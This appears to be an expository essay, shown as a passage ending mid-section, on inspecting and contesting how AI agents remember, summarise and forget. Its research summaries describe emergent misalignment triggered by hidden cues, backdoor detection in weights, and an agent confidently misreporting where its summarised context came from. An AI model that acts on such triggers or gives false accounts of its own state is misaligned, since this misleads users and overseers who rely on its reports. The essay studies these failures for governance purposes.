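# Procedural alignment: inspecting and contesting how an AI agent remembers, summarises and forgets

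## The idea, and the parts of an agent that remembers

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that gives it tools, instructions and usually some memory, so that it can act over many steps. Alignment is the effort to make such systems behave as people intend. Procedural alignment, applied to memory, is the idea that the people an agent affects should be able to inspect how it remembers, summarises and forgets information, and to challenge that process when it goes wrong. On this view, an agent's behaviour comes partly from a history that people can read and correct, so it makes little sense to treat that behaviour as a fixed and opaque product of the model's training.

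"The people an agent affects" includes users, the organisation that deploys the agent, auditors, and third parties about whom the agent merely holds information. Their interests in a memory often conflict, so control over it is partly a question of power. In a passage that appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI agents memory raises policy and privacy questions* (2025), Joshua Joseph and Kevin Frazier argued that whoever decides what agents remember, for how long, and whether those memories can move between platforms will help settle "the balance of power between individuals and corporations".

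The proposal has no founding text. It combines ideas from research on agent memory, the governance of long-running agents, and contestability. A system is contestable if it lets people challenge a decision or rule and get a reasoned answer and a remedy.

### What the agent consists of

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers cannot update them quickly. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents memory as what lets an agent adapt anyway.

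Any information a model uses beyond its training has to be in its input. The context window is the limited amount of text the model can read at once. Waites (2026), in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, put its size in March 2026 at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for most models and perhaps a million for the best. An academic paper takes roughly 10,000 tokens, so thirty papers would not fit in the smaller window. The model also doesn't store the conversation between messages, so a separate program keeps the history and sends all of it back with each new message.

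That program is part of the scaffold, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and manages its memory. Persistent memory is information that the scaffold stores outside the model's parameters, for instance in a text file, a database or a graph of linked facts, and keeps for later sessions. A memory entry is a single stored item, such as a note or a summary.

The memory policy is the set of rules, written or learned, that decides what the agent stores, condenses, retrieves and deletes. *REM* (2026), a study of memory for coding agents, treats memory as a policy for deciding what to consolidate, when to surface it and what to retire. Developers can swap and measure each of these three decisions separately. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?*, an engineering guide from October 2026, likewise says that its four operations are "not four model behaviors".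 The guide's questions for each operation are who decides, which component does the work, where the data live and how the operation fails. Someone challenging an agent's memory would want answers to the same questions.

These parts explain why one model can act in different ways. Hu and colleagues write the agent's action at step $t$ as

$$a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent currently observes, $m_t$ is what it has retrieved from memory, $Q$ is the task, and $\pi$ is the decision rule that the model and its parameters supply. Keep $\pi$, $o_t$ and $Q$ the same, change $m_t$, and $a_t$ can change. Two tenants who send an identical request to the same model on the same afternoon can get different answers, because the scaffold has put different notes beside the request. Letta's *Continual Learning*, a post by a company that builds such agents, compresses the point into a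 formula: an agent is "weights plus context". How far memory actually rivals the parameters as a source of behaviour is an empirical matter.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent episodic if it resets after each task. Such an agent has no lasting memory to inspect or contest. An always-on agent keeps an identity across sessions, maintains lasting information that it can change, and uses that information in later actions. This definition includes an agent that runs once a day and consults its notes, but excludes one that runs all day and erases its memory between requests. The lasting information can include notes about people, as well as permissions, access credentials and lists of unfinished commitments, any of which can authorise an action long after someone meant it to expire.

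In an always-on agent, more than the model has to be aligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) observes that people who disagree about alignment often disagree more about which object they are trying to align than about the properties it should have. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that once information outlives a task and shapes later behaviour, the object to align is the whole persistent system, including the architecture around the model. Herd (2025) had already stated the basic claim in the title of *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*.

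### One full cycle, in an invented case

Imagine a housing provider whose agent handles messages from tenants. In March a tenant writes, "I will pay late this month, my mother is in hospital." The agent stores "pays late". In June it condenses this to "unreliable payer". After 90 days it deletes the original message. In September the tenant asks for a payment plan, and the agent refuses.

The cycle begins when the agent observes something. In March the scaffold places the tenant's message in the context window. While the message is there, the model has all the relevant facts: the tenant is late for one month only, has a reason, and gave notice.

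Next the agent writes to memory. Hu and colleagues describe this step as an operator $F$, which takes the existing memory $M_t$ and new material $\phi_t$ (tool outputs, feedback, the model's own reasoning) and extracts what may be useful later, instead of keeping the full history. In the housing case, $F$ turns a sentence about one month into a note about a habit. The note has lost its scope, meaning the situations in which a remembered fact is warranted. It also presents an announcement as a fact, since "pays late" doesn't show whether the rent really came late. Ding and colleagues place a validation step, which they call "the missing gate", after writing, where a system would check an entry before relying on it.

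Summarising replaces stored text with a shorter version. Engineers call it compaction within a session and consolidation across sessions. It falls under a second operator in Hu and colleagues' scheme, $E$, which can merge duplicate entries, resolve conflicts and drop what seems of little use:

$$M_{t+1} = E(F(M_t, \phi_t))$$

The June step is a consolidation, and it turns a description of conduct into a judgment of a person. This kind of drift is plausible. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that current models overgeneralise the lessons they rewrite, and that small errors compound because each rewrite starts from the previous one. Those experiments used benchmark tasks rather than files on people, so they support the housing case only by analogy. Waites sketches a closer parallel for compaction, in which someone tells a chatbot about a gambling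 problem and then talks about sport for four hours. The summary keeps the sport but omits the gambling problem, so the chatbot no longer has that warning when the user asks for betting tips. Waites thinks this probably explains why some chatbots point vulnerable people to casinos, but has not examined the logs of any real case.

*Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) counts decay, merging and compression as forgetting, along with deletion, and gives good reasons for all of them: similar memories interfere with one another less, searching takes little computation, and the system can honour deletion requests. The 90-day rule deletes only the original message. That seems sound for privacy, especially as the message holds health information about the tenant's mother, who never dealt with the agent. But *Deployment time memorization foundation model agents*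 warns that an agent may have copied the same information into summaries, caches and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text so that software can search it by meaning), and that deleting the raw record may not be enough. In the housing case, deletion makes things worse for the tenant, because the entry "unreliable payer" remains but loses its provenance, the record of where it came from and how it changed, so there is no source to check it against.

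When the tenant writes again in September, the agent retrieves. A third operator builds a query from the current situation and returns matching entries:

$$m_t = R(M_t, o_t, Q)$$

The output of $R$ goes into the context window and becomes part of the operative context, the information that guides an action, as distinct from everything in storage. Even if the provider's accounts showed that rent had been paid on time since April, those records might never reach the context window. Ding and colleagues describe this failure, in which a months-old summary overrides fresh evidence because it "retrieves more strongly".

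The agent then acts on what it has retrieved. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* points out that in an ordinary search system a person reads the results and decides what to make of them, whereas here the reader is a model. A housing officer who found "unreliable payer" in a file might have asked who wrote it and why. The model reads the note together with the request and writes a refusal, which may then be used in the next memory entry.

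It is hard to identify the step where this went wrong, because short notes save space, consolidation keeps a file usable, and deleting old messages protects people. The harm comes from the order in which these ordinary operations happened, and by September nobody can tell that order from any single item in the store.

Ding and colleagues add audit and rollback to the loop, two stages that the tenant would now need. Rollback means restoring an earlier state of the memory and repairing whatever the agent derived from the faulty one. Research has concentrated on other stages. Of the 435 works they coded, 269 dealt with retrieval, 200 with writing and 27 with rollback. They present these figures as a rough map of the literature rather than a complete count, though a gap of that size would probably remain even if many works were miscounted.

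### Contents and process

Suppose the provider shows the tenant everything the agent currently holds. The tenant finds "unreliable payer" and can dispute it, but cannot see the March message, the June rewriting or the deletion. In Hu and colleagues' notation, the tenant sees the September value of $M$ but not what $F$, $E$ and $R$ did. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), which audits the claims that AI companions make about themselves, finds that the same is generally true of systems that let users look at a memory. Users see its contents at one moment, but not what the system discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry.

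Process transparency is access to how memory is formed, changed and used, as well as to its present contents. A tenant who can see only the contents can ask the provider to remove two words. Seeing the process would also let the tenant object to the rule that turned one late month into a trait. That rule may have produced notes about other tenants too.

Asking the agent is a poor substitute. Waites set up an agent so that a single message would trigger compaction, and the log showed that 3,404 tokens were reduced to 541. The agent denied having experienced compaction when asked. When asked where the summary in its window had come from, it replied, confidently and wrongly, that the system had supplied a briefing at the start of the conversation. After Waites added one line to its input giving the number of past compactions, the same model answered correctly. This was an informal test of one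 agent, but the cause is not specific to that agent. Code outside the agent did the summarising between two turns, and the model had no information about the change except its result.

One reason to start with memory is that people can read it. Letta contrasts stored text, which anyone can open, compare with an earlier version and restore, with changes to parameters, which are opaque and whose faults appear only under systematic testing. Letta sells the stored-text approach, and the contrast holds best for plain text. Hu and colleagues distinguish token-level memory, which people can read, from parametric memory in the weights and latent memory in the model's internal representations. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that an agent's beliefs may be spread across explicit memory, retrieved context, accumulated summaries and parameters, and that only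 some of these beliefs are stored as statements. Correcting a note may therefore not correct everything the agent has absorbed. Procedural alignment applies most directly to the memory that people can open and read.

### Other meanings of similar phrases

"Procedural alignment" has no settled meaning, and the first use of the term for memory is unknown. Several related terms are easy to confuse with it.

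Procedural memory means stored know-how. Dolezal (2026), in *Procedural Memory for Coding Agents*, describes it as a reusable method, together with a sense of when to apply it and how to check the outcome. A coding agent might learn that one command starts the services its tests need, while a more obvious command fails without those services. The term comes from cognitive science, where it contrasts with memory for facts. Procedural memory is one kind of thing an agent can store, while procedural alignment concerns how the agent handles everything it stores, including entries such as "unreliable payer" that are not know-how. *ALLOY* (2025) uses "procedural human-agent alignment" in a sense close to know-how, where an agent watches a user carry out a task and infers how that person likes it done.

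*Procedural Alignment* (Hallgren, 2026) uses the same phrase for something much larger. Hallgren worries that AI systems could satisfy human preferences well and still crowd people out of the collective processes through which societies work out their values. Since nobody knows which moral position is correct, Hallgren proposes to optimise for long-run moral value under a constraint: uncertainty about the positions near the current one must stay above a minimum, so that better ones remain discoverable. The model is biological homeostasis, in which a cell keeps several metabolic pathways open because its next food is unpredictable. Hallgren's procedures are those of a free press, courts and democratic debate, and do not include how an agent keeps notes about a tenant.

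Another view, called "fair process", holds that people who cannot agree on values may still agree on a legitimate way of deciding, and that this can be enough for alignment. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects that an agreed procedure does not reduce opacity, and opacity is the tenant's whole problem in September.

The idea closest to procedural alignment is process alignment, which Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues proposed in 2023 in a paper whose current version is *Interactive AI Alignment* (2025). They divide a user's work with an AI into agreeing on what it should do, agreeing on how it should do it, and checking the result. Process alignment is the second of these. For example, a coding assistant that names the libraries and style it will use before it writes a to-do app gives its user some control over its method and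 some insight into it. *SPEAR* (2026) also uses the term, applying it to the coordination of agency between a user and an agent acting on that user's behalf. Terry and colleagues also want people to be able to observe and audit the process, which is close to what procedural alignment means for memory. But they consider only end users who work directly with an AI towards a specific goal. That leaves out the June consolidation, which happened between conversations without the tenant's involvement, and the tenant's mother, who was never a user.

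## Does behaviour come from the parameters or from accumulated memory?

The refusal in the housing case could be due to the note, "unreliable payer", or to the model, which training may have made quick to treat any such note as grounds for refusal. If the model accounts for nearly all of the refusal, letting tenants read and correct their files achieves little, because a fairer note would have led to the same answer. Procedural alignment therefore depends partly on the empirical claim that an agent's stored memory makes a real difference to its behaviour.

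### The case for the parameters

According to the parameter account, training fixes a model's dispositions and memory only triggers them. The strongest evidence for this is emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original 2025 experiment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, though researchers still dispute why narrow training has such broad effects.

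Training on harmless examples can hide emergent misalignment without removing it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that 200 such examples suppressed it entirely in a model fine-tuned on insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues later fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, then asked them open questions such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. They then added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which makes the request look a little like the coding data. At 20% insecure code, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Code-related cues also brought out misaligned answers in models that had received 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure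 code.

A second dataset, made up of recipes, showed the same effect. GPT-4o learned from a mixture in which every fish recipe contained poison and every other recipe was safe. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

This complicates governing an agent by inspecting its memory. Suppose a user once asked for answers as Python strings and the agent saved the preference. An auditor would find an accurate, unobjectionable formatting note, while the dangerous part would be in the parameters. Dubiński and colleagues put their cues in prompts and did not test stored notes, but a scaffold delivers a stored note to the model as part of the same input, so a note could plausibly have the same effect.

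The disposition may even predate the bad training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a model read identical responses twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful, and recorded how the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) differed. The differences overlapped heavily across four unrelated subject areas. Blocking that shared component throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without the harmful training produced misaligned answers at rates up to 45.4%, while random components of the same size had no such effect. The results come from one model with 14 billion parameters, and the blocking also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tune was supposed to teach.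 Consistent with this, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before a narrow fine-tune could predict how aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Developers also instil dispositions deliberately, by training a model on a constitution, a written statement of the rules and values it should follow. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a procedure in which the model first trains on synthetic documents that describe the rules in various settings. Then a model answers questions to which the rules apply, with the constitution in its context window. The experimenters keep the answers and reasoning that fit the rules, and train on them with the constitution removed. Finally, a second model checks new answers against the constitution and supplies a reward. The aim is for the model to follow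 the rules because of its parameters, without needing the constitution in its context window.

An obvious objection to the parameter account is that models change character over long conversations. This is usually called *persona drift*, and researchers have measured it within eight rounds of a model talking to itself. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a view on which a model without a human partner settles into whatever character training reinforced most. If that is right, a defender of the parameter account can attribute even this drift to the parameters.

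### How far people can read the parameters

Letta's contrast between readable text and opaque parameters is less sharp than it used to be. Researchers can now find *persona vectors*, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier work found that how far fine-tuning moves a model along such a direction correlates strongly with how much the model then shows the trait. That work also proposed using the vectors to flag suspicious data before training.

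Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped characters instead of single traits. They had three open models play 275 roles, from editor to leviathan, and averaged the activations for each. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 dimensions explained 70% of the variation between roles. The main dimension ran from theatrical characters such as ghosts and bards to sober ones such as reviewers and consultants, with the model's default assistant character near the sober end. They then stopped activations from falling below a typical value on that dimension. This cut harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that asked the model to play a villainous character, with no loss on four tests of ability.

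These methods read what a model computes as it runs. Reading its parameters is much harder. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) trained a language model to answer questions about another network's raw weights, and used it to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. In the easiest test, on networks of about 2,000 parameters each, it detected 94% of those with backdoors and wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones. *Imprint Reader* (Chen, Lin and Shao, 2026) used a more realistic size. It trained a reader to describe in plain language what a 14-billion-parameter model had learned from each change made to it. In a hundred tries at each unseen change, the reader produced at least one correct description for 16% of changes in behaviour and 2% of new facts, but someone who did not already know the answer would still have to pick it out of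 the hundred.

So parameters are partly readable, but mostly by specialists and only with access to the model's internals. A tenant doesn't have that access, and a housing provider that rents a commercial model usually doesn't either.

### The case for accumulated state

The rival account treats behaviour as a trajectory. What an agent does today depends on what it stored last month, which depended on what it did before that. Ding and colleagues point out that the usual safety argument for an agent covers only a single episode. On that argument, the agent will behave well if the prompt is clean and it has authority for its tool calls. The argument fails once an agent with a clean prompt can still act on something false that it stored months earlier.

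Stored text changes what agents do. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents remembered preferences, such as thrift or impatience, and then professional tasks to which those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the agents' choices of tool settings got worse at a rate of between 0.38 and 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. Some deployed agents also load a self-description from a file called SOUL.md. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) found that agents with different versions of this file behaved very differently on a social network. An agent described as an explainer averaged 261 words per contribution, while one described as an oracle averaged nine.

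The trajectory account needs more than this, though. It needs change that accumulates. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "goal drift" for the case where biases build up in memory until an agent's behaviour departs from its original instructions. The most explicit model of how that could happen is Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*. Tallam describes an agent at time $t$ by a state $x_t$ with five layers. The layers are pretraining (the model's basic training on large amounts of text), post-training alignment (the later training that shapes refusals and values), self-narrative (files such as SOUL.md), memory, and any changes the agent makes to its own weights while in use. Two rules drive the system:

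$$a_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid u_t, x_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = M(x_t, u_t, e_t, a_t)$$

The first rule picks an action $a_t$ from the current task $u_t$ and the current state. The second produces the next state from the current state, the task, the action and any feedback $e_t$ from the world. ($M$ is an update rule here, but in Hu and colleagues' notation it was the store of memories.) The argument rests on the loop between the two rules, in which an action helps to set the state and the state sets the next action. Overseers see only a projection of the state, $y_t = O(x_t)$, so an agent can change faster than their view of it does.

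To compare the layers, Tallam gives each a score for how hard it is to govern:

$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1 - r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects what happens downstream, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change, and $o$ how easily they can observe it. The constant $\varepsilon = 0.05$ keeps the score finite when almost nothing is visible. For memory this gives

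$$g = \frac{0.70 \times 0.80 \times (1 - 0.35)}{0.55 + 0.05} \approx 0.61$$

| Layer | $\mu$ | $c$ | $r$ | $o$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Post-training alignment | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Self-narrative | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Weights changed in use | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

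Tallam chose the inputs for illustration rather than measuring them, so the exact ranking means little. If weights changed at a rate of 0.13 instead of 0.20, memory would rank first. In an agent that never changes its own weights, the bottom row is zero and memory is the hardest layer to govern by a wide margin.

The formula is still useful for showing what procedural alignment would have to change. Raising the observability of memory from 0.55 to 0.95, with the other inputs unchanged, lowers memory's score from 0.61 to 0.36. Raising reversibility from 0.35 to 0.80 instead lowers it to 0.19, so with these inputs, being able to undo a change helps more than being able to see it.

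However, $g$ does not measure how much of an agent's behaviour a layer explains. Post-training alignment gets a low score because it seldom changes, even though Tallam gives it a larger downstream effect than memory, so someone who thinks behaviour comes from the parameters could accept every number in the table.

### An agent that stayed hasty

Tallam also tested whether restoring the visible part of an agent returns its behaviour to normal. The agent began with a self-description that included instructions to be careful and open about uncertainty. In an edited version, the instructions were to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats. In a training phase, users repeatedly asked for speed ("our team hates long analysis"), and whether those exchanges were stored depended on the scaffold.

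Tallam compared four conditions on five tasks where haste could do damage, such as approving a vendor contract or handling a suspicious payment. A judge model, meaning a second language model that grades the answers, scored how strongly each response showed the hasty trait, from 1 to 7. The agent with the original description and no memory averaged 2.0. With the edited description alone it averaged 7.0, and with the edited description plus the memories it had built up under it, 7.0 again. In the fourth condition Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. The score fell only to 5.4. Tallam expresses the remainder as a hysteresis ratio, the share of the shift that survives the revert:

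$$\hat{H} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two-thirds of the change outlasted the correction. Someone who read only the self-description would have seen a careful agent.

The test was small, with five hand-written tasks and one model family supplying both the agent and the judge. A bigger problem for the trajectory account is that no condition exposes an agent to the same hurried users while keeping the careful self-description throughout. One of those users told the agent to remember that "speed and momentum matter more than completeness" for the team. If the scaffold stored that, an agent that favours speed afterwards may be doing as its users asked, and the edited self-description may have contributed nothing to the 5.4. The experiment does show that stored notes can outweigh a restored self-description, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that the earlier edit kept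 affecting behaviour through those notes.

In a second pilot, Tallam dropped the judge and measured how far the text of each response differed from the control response. The pilot covered ten tasks and two small models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. In terms of meaning, the ratio of surviving drift was 0.78 for one model and 0.80 for the other. The stored memory this time was fifty short technical questions and answers, unrelated to the tasks, so it contained no request for haste. Yet the restored agents' responses were about as far from the control as those of agents with the edited description and no memory. Tallam concedes that the pilot cannot distinguish a lasting effect of the edit from the effect of putting any extra text in front of a model. The control also served as its own reference, so the pilot did not measure how far two ordinary answers to the same task would differ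 anyway.

### Swapping memories between simulated agents

*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, November 2026) came closer to separating the causes. The experimenters built a simulated society of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt describing its character and a memory that it wrote for itself. The agents had no assigned goal and could post, message one another or do nothing. The experimenters ran the society ten times from the same starting point, saving complete copies of the agents along the way.

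In a separate run they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, which scored far outside the ordinary range on a battery of 105 personality measures. They then made hybrids from the saved copies. One had an ordinary agent's persona and the authoritarian agent's memory, and another had the authoritarian persona and the ordinary agent's memory. On a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the most extreme authoritarian result, the first hybrid scored 0.66 and the second 0.64. Across twenty such pairings, swapping either the persona or the memory moved the recipient about 60% of the way towards its donor, and swapping memory had a very slightly larger effect.

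The two 60% figures add up to more than 100% of the distance, so the contributions of persona and memory to an agent's character must overlap. Alisch and colleagues say this is probably because an agent with the authoritarian persona wrote the authoritarian agent's memory, so the notes contain some of that persona.

They also swapped the stored state of two agents in a live society, left their personas unchanged, and restarted it. Agents in this society narrate before they act, and in all 88 turns after the swap the narration was closer to the donor's usual voice than to the agent's own. However, the swap included conversation history as well as memory. The history holds many examples of the donor talking, and the model may just have carried on in the same style. All the swaps also used the same authoritarian donor, world and model.

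Model choice also changed the agents' measured personality and the structure of their society. With the same personas and software, agents running on Qwen3.5 kept up lasting contact with about three others each, and agents on Llama 4 Scout with fewer than three. Agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash kept up contact with 39 out of a possible 49, though only one run used that model. The study's memory swaps are not relevant to this difference, because the parameters produced it from the same personas.

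### One note, two models

Tallam's revert test and the memory swaps both keep the parameters fixed across conditions, so any systematic difference in behaviour must come from the input. These experiments can therefore show that memory causes a change, but not how much the parameters contribute, because the parameters never vary. For example, a note like "unreliable payer" may cause an agent to treat two tenants differently, while the parameters determine how the agent responds to the note.

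Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a way to put both causes into one equation. Let $c$ be a way of behaving, such as acting out a certain persona, let $c'$ be its absence, and let $x$ be the text in the context window. Then

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

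The first term on the right is the model's starting inclination, which comes from training. The second is the evidence from the context. Bigelow and colleagues tested this by showing small open models up to 128 examples of answers in a particular style, such as a narcissist's. They then recorded how readily the models answered a new question in that style. As examples were added, behaviour changed slowly, then abruptly, then levelled off. The fitted equation predicted held-out results with a correlation of 0.98.

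Suppose, as an invented example, that each note in a file doubles the odds that an agent treats a tenant harshly. (This is a simplification, because later examples count for less than earlier ones in the fitted model.) If a model starts with odds of one to a thousand, five notes raise the chance of harshness to 3%, ten to 51% and fifteen to 97%. If another model starts at one to a million, the same fifteen notes raise it only to 3%. The notes caused the harshness in the first model, but fifteen were enough because its training had given it higher starting odds.

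Correcting a long file may barely change the agent's behaviour. In the first model, deleting three notes out of ten cuts the chance of harsh treatment from 51% to 11%, but deleting three out of twenty leaves it above 99%, even if those three notes were just as wrong.

Bigelow and colleagues used example conversations rather than stored notes, so it is unclear how well the equation fits agents with memory. But the results on agents agree with its general form. In the tool experiments of Dabas and colleagues, models with biased memories caused damage at rates that differed by more than a factor of two. In Tallam's second pilot, the same edit to the self-description shortened the OpenAI model's answers from about 1,580 characters to 508, but the Anthropic model's only from 1,726 to 1,530.

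Lu and colleagues found that in long conversations, a model's position on the assistant dimension depended mostly on the latest user message and very little on its position a turn earlier. This counts against looser descriptions of behaviour as a trajectory. The model seems to have little momentum of its own, so in an agent with persistent memory the momentum has to come from the scaffold, which keeps returning old notes to the model's context. Lu and colleagues also conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to their default character, which leaves room for those notes to have an effect. Tallam emphasises drift but accepts that post-training alignment often still outweighs shallow edits to a self-description.

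The strong claim that behaviour comes from the parameters and memory only triggers it therefore looks wrong for ordinary conduct, such as how hasty, thrifty or severe an agent is. It looks more plausible for the rare and serious behaviour that Dubiński and colleagues found, where an innocuous cue triggers something learned in training. There is little evidence from real deployments for either conclusion, and none of these studies measured a working agent that had spent a year writing notes about real people.

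### Who can challenge what

If behaviour came only from the parameters, the tenant would have almost nobody to complain to. The model's developer could retrain it, and the provider could switch to a different one, but neither would do so over a single payment plan. Outsiders can read the text that some training starts from. For example, *Constitutional adapters* (2026) uses the 2026 revision of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models as training material, a document of 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens. People can argue with a clause in it, but the clause describes how the model is intended to behave, and work on emergent misalignment shows that what a model learns can go well beyond what its training examples spell out.

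A tenant can contest behaviour more easily when it comes from accumulated memory. The tenant can dispute both the memory entry and the rule that produced it. The provider can answer because it runs the memory or pays someone who does, and it can act on the dispute without retraining a model.

Memory is also easier to repair than parameters. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a misaligned model's weights after training, and the disposition survived all of them. Tallam observes that if someone restores an agent's original self-description and clears its memory, the model receives exactly the same input as an agent that never changed. If the parameters are fixed, its behaviour must then return to baseline, apart from random variation between answers. This is guaranteed only for a complete reset, which would also erase anything useful the agent had learned. Most complaints would ask for a partial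 repair, which might not restore the original behaviour.

Because the parameters and the accumulated memory both affect the agent's behaviour, a tenant can get an unfair note corrected and still be refused a payment plan. Suppose the provider changes the entry to "paid late once, with notice, for a family emergency", and the agent refuses again. The fault now lies in how the model interprets a fair record, or in the provider's instructions, so editing the note further will not help. The tenant has to take the complaint from the people who keep the memory to the people who chose the model, and perhaps to its developer. Each of them has an incentive to blame another. The provider can say that the model made the decision, and the developer can say that its output only reflected the notes. Rerunning the request with the corrected note, and then with a different model, would help to settle who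 is right, and the provider can do this far more easily than the tenant.

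## How agents retain and summarise

Correcting a memory entry such as "unreliable payer" fixes only that entry. To challenge the process that produced it, a person has to know how entries get into memory and how the system later rewrites them.

### How an entry gets into memory

Hu and colleagues note that an agent need not store or rewrite memories at every step. Some scaffolds append each observation as it arrives, while others wait until a task ends and then extract what looks reusable. Many current frameworks let the model decide whether and when to write. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave models a tool for reading and writing files, plus a reminder to use it. When users complained that lax feedback had let them down, three of the models wrote a note every time, while Claude Opus 4.7 wrote one in 70% of sessions. Whether a remark is recorded therefore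 depends partly on the model.

Running short of space can also lead an agent to write to memory. Inspect, a model-testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compacts a conversation by default once the context window is 90% full. According to UK AISI's *Compaction*, Inspect can first warn the model to save content to memory. An entry written at that point reflects what looked important when space was running out.

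A tenant could object to the trigger, because a message saying that one payment will be late is weak grounds for opening a file on someone's payment habits. The provider could have the agent write only after a payment has arrived late.

The agent can then write the entry itself, as it did in Liang and colleagues' work, or a separate component can write it, often a second language model call with its own instructions. Users can sometimes contribute directly. In the design that Waites describes, a user can tell the agent to pin a document, and compaction then keeps that document word for word. The housing tenant has no such power, and the tenant's mother doesn't know that a file exists. Both could reasonably ask to add a statement of their own that the agent may not condense.

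When an agent composes a summary, it also selects what to include. The tenant can therefore object that "pays late" leaves out qualifiers, such as the month and the reason, without disputing any of the words the agent stored.

Finally, the scaffold has to combine the new entry with the old ones. It can append the new entry, merge it with a near-duplicate, use it to replace an entry that contradicts it, or have a model rewrite the old entry in place. Suppose the tenant pays early in July. An agent that appends would then hold both "pays late" and "paid early in July". An agent that rewrites might produce "irregular payer", which counts the early payment against the tenant. The tenant could object to the rule for handling conflicts, and ask whether a bad judgment is harder to remove than to create.

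### When a note covers more than the person said

Liang and colleagues use the term *memory trap* for cases where an agent overgeneralises from a harmless interaction and later does something unsafe or unreliable. This can happen without an attacker, so a filter for malicious content would not detect it.

They define it in terms of scope. Let $H$ be the original interaction and $m$ the memory that the agent keeps of it. Then $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ is the set of situations in which the preference or procedure learned from $H$ is warranted, $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ is the set of situations that the memory's wording covers, and $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ is the set in which the agent $\pi$ actually acts on it. A note is too broad if

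$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus\mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

which means that its wording covers at least one situation that the interaction did not justify. In the housing case, $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ is the March rent. "Pays late" covers every month's rent, and "unreliable payer" covers almost any decision about money, including a payment plan.

An unwarranted action takes place in some situation $x$ that belongs to $\mathrm{sc}_\pi(m)$ but not to $\mathrm{sc}(H)$. It can come about by two routes:

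- If $x\in\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the agent followed a note that was too broad. The mistake happened in writing.
- If $x\notin\mathrm{sc}(m)$, the note was narrow enough and the agent stretched it. The mistake happened in reading.

A raw transcript is the interaction itself, so $\mathrm{sc}(m)=\mathrm{sc}(H)$, and any unwarranted action that it leads to must come from reading.

Dropping a single condition from a note can cause an agent to do harm. Suppose acting without asking is right in one context, $c_0$, and harmful everywhere else. A full note stores "act directly, in $c_0$", and a shortened one stores only "act directly". An agent that follows the full note exactly does no harm. With the shortened note, it does harm whenever a later situation $x$ differs from $c_0$, so its rate of harm is $P(x\neq c_0)$. If nine in ten later situations differ, the rate rises from zero to 90%, even though the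 action was correct where the agent learned it.

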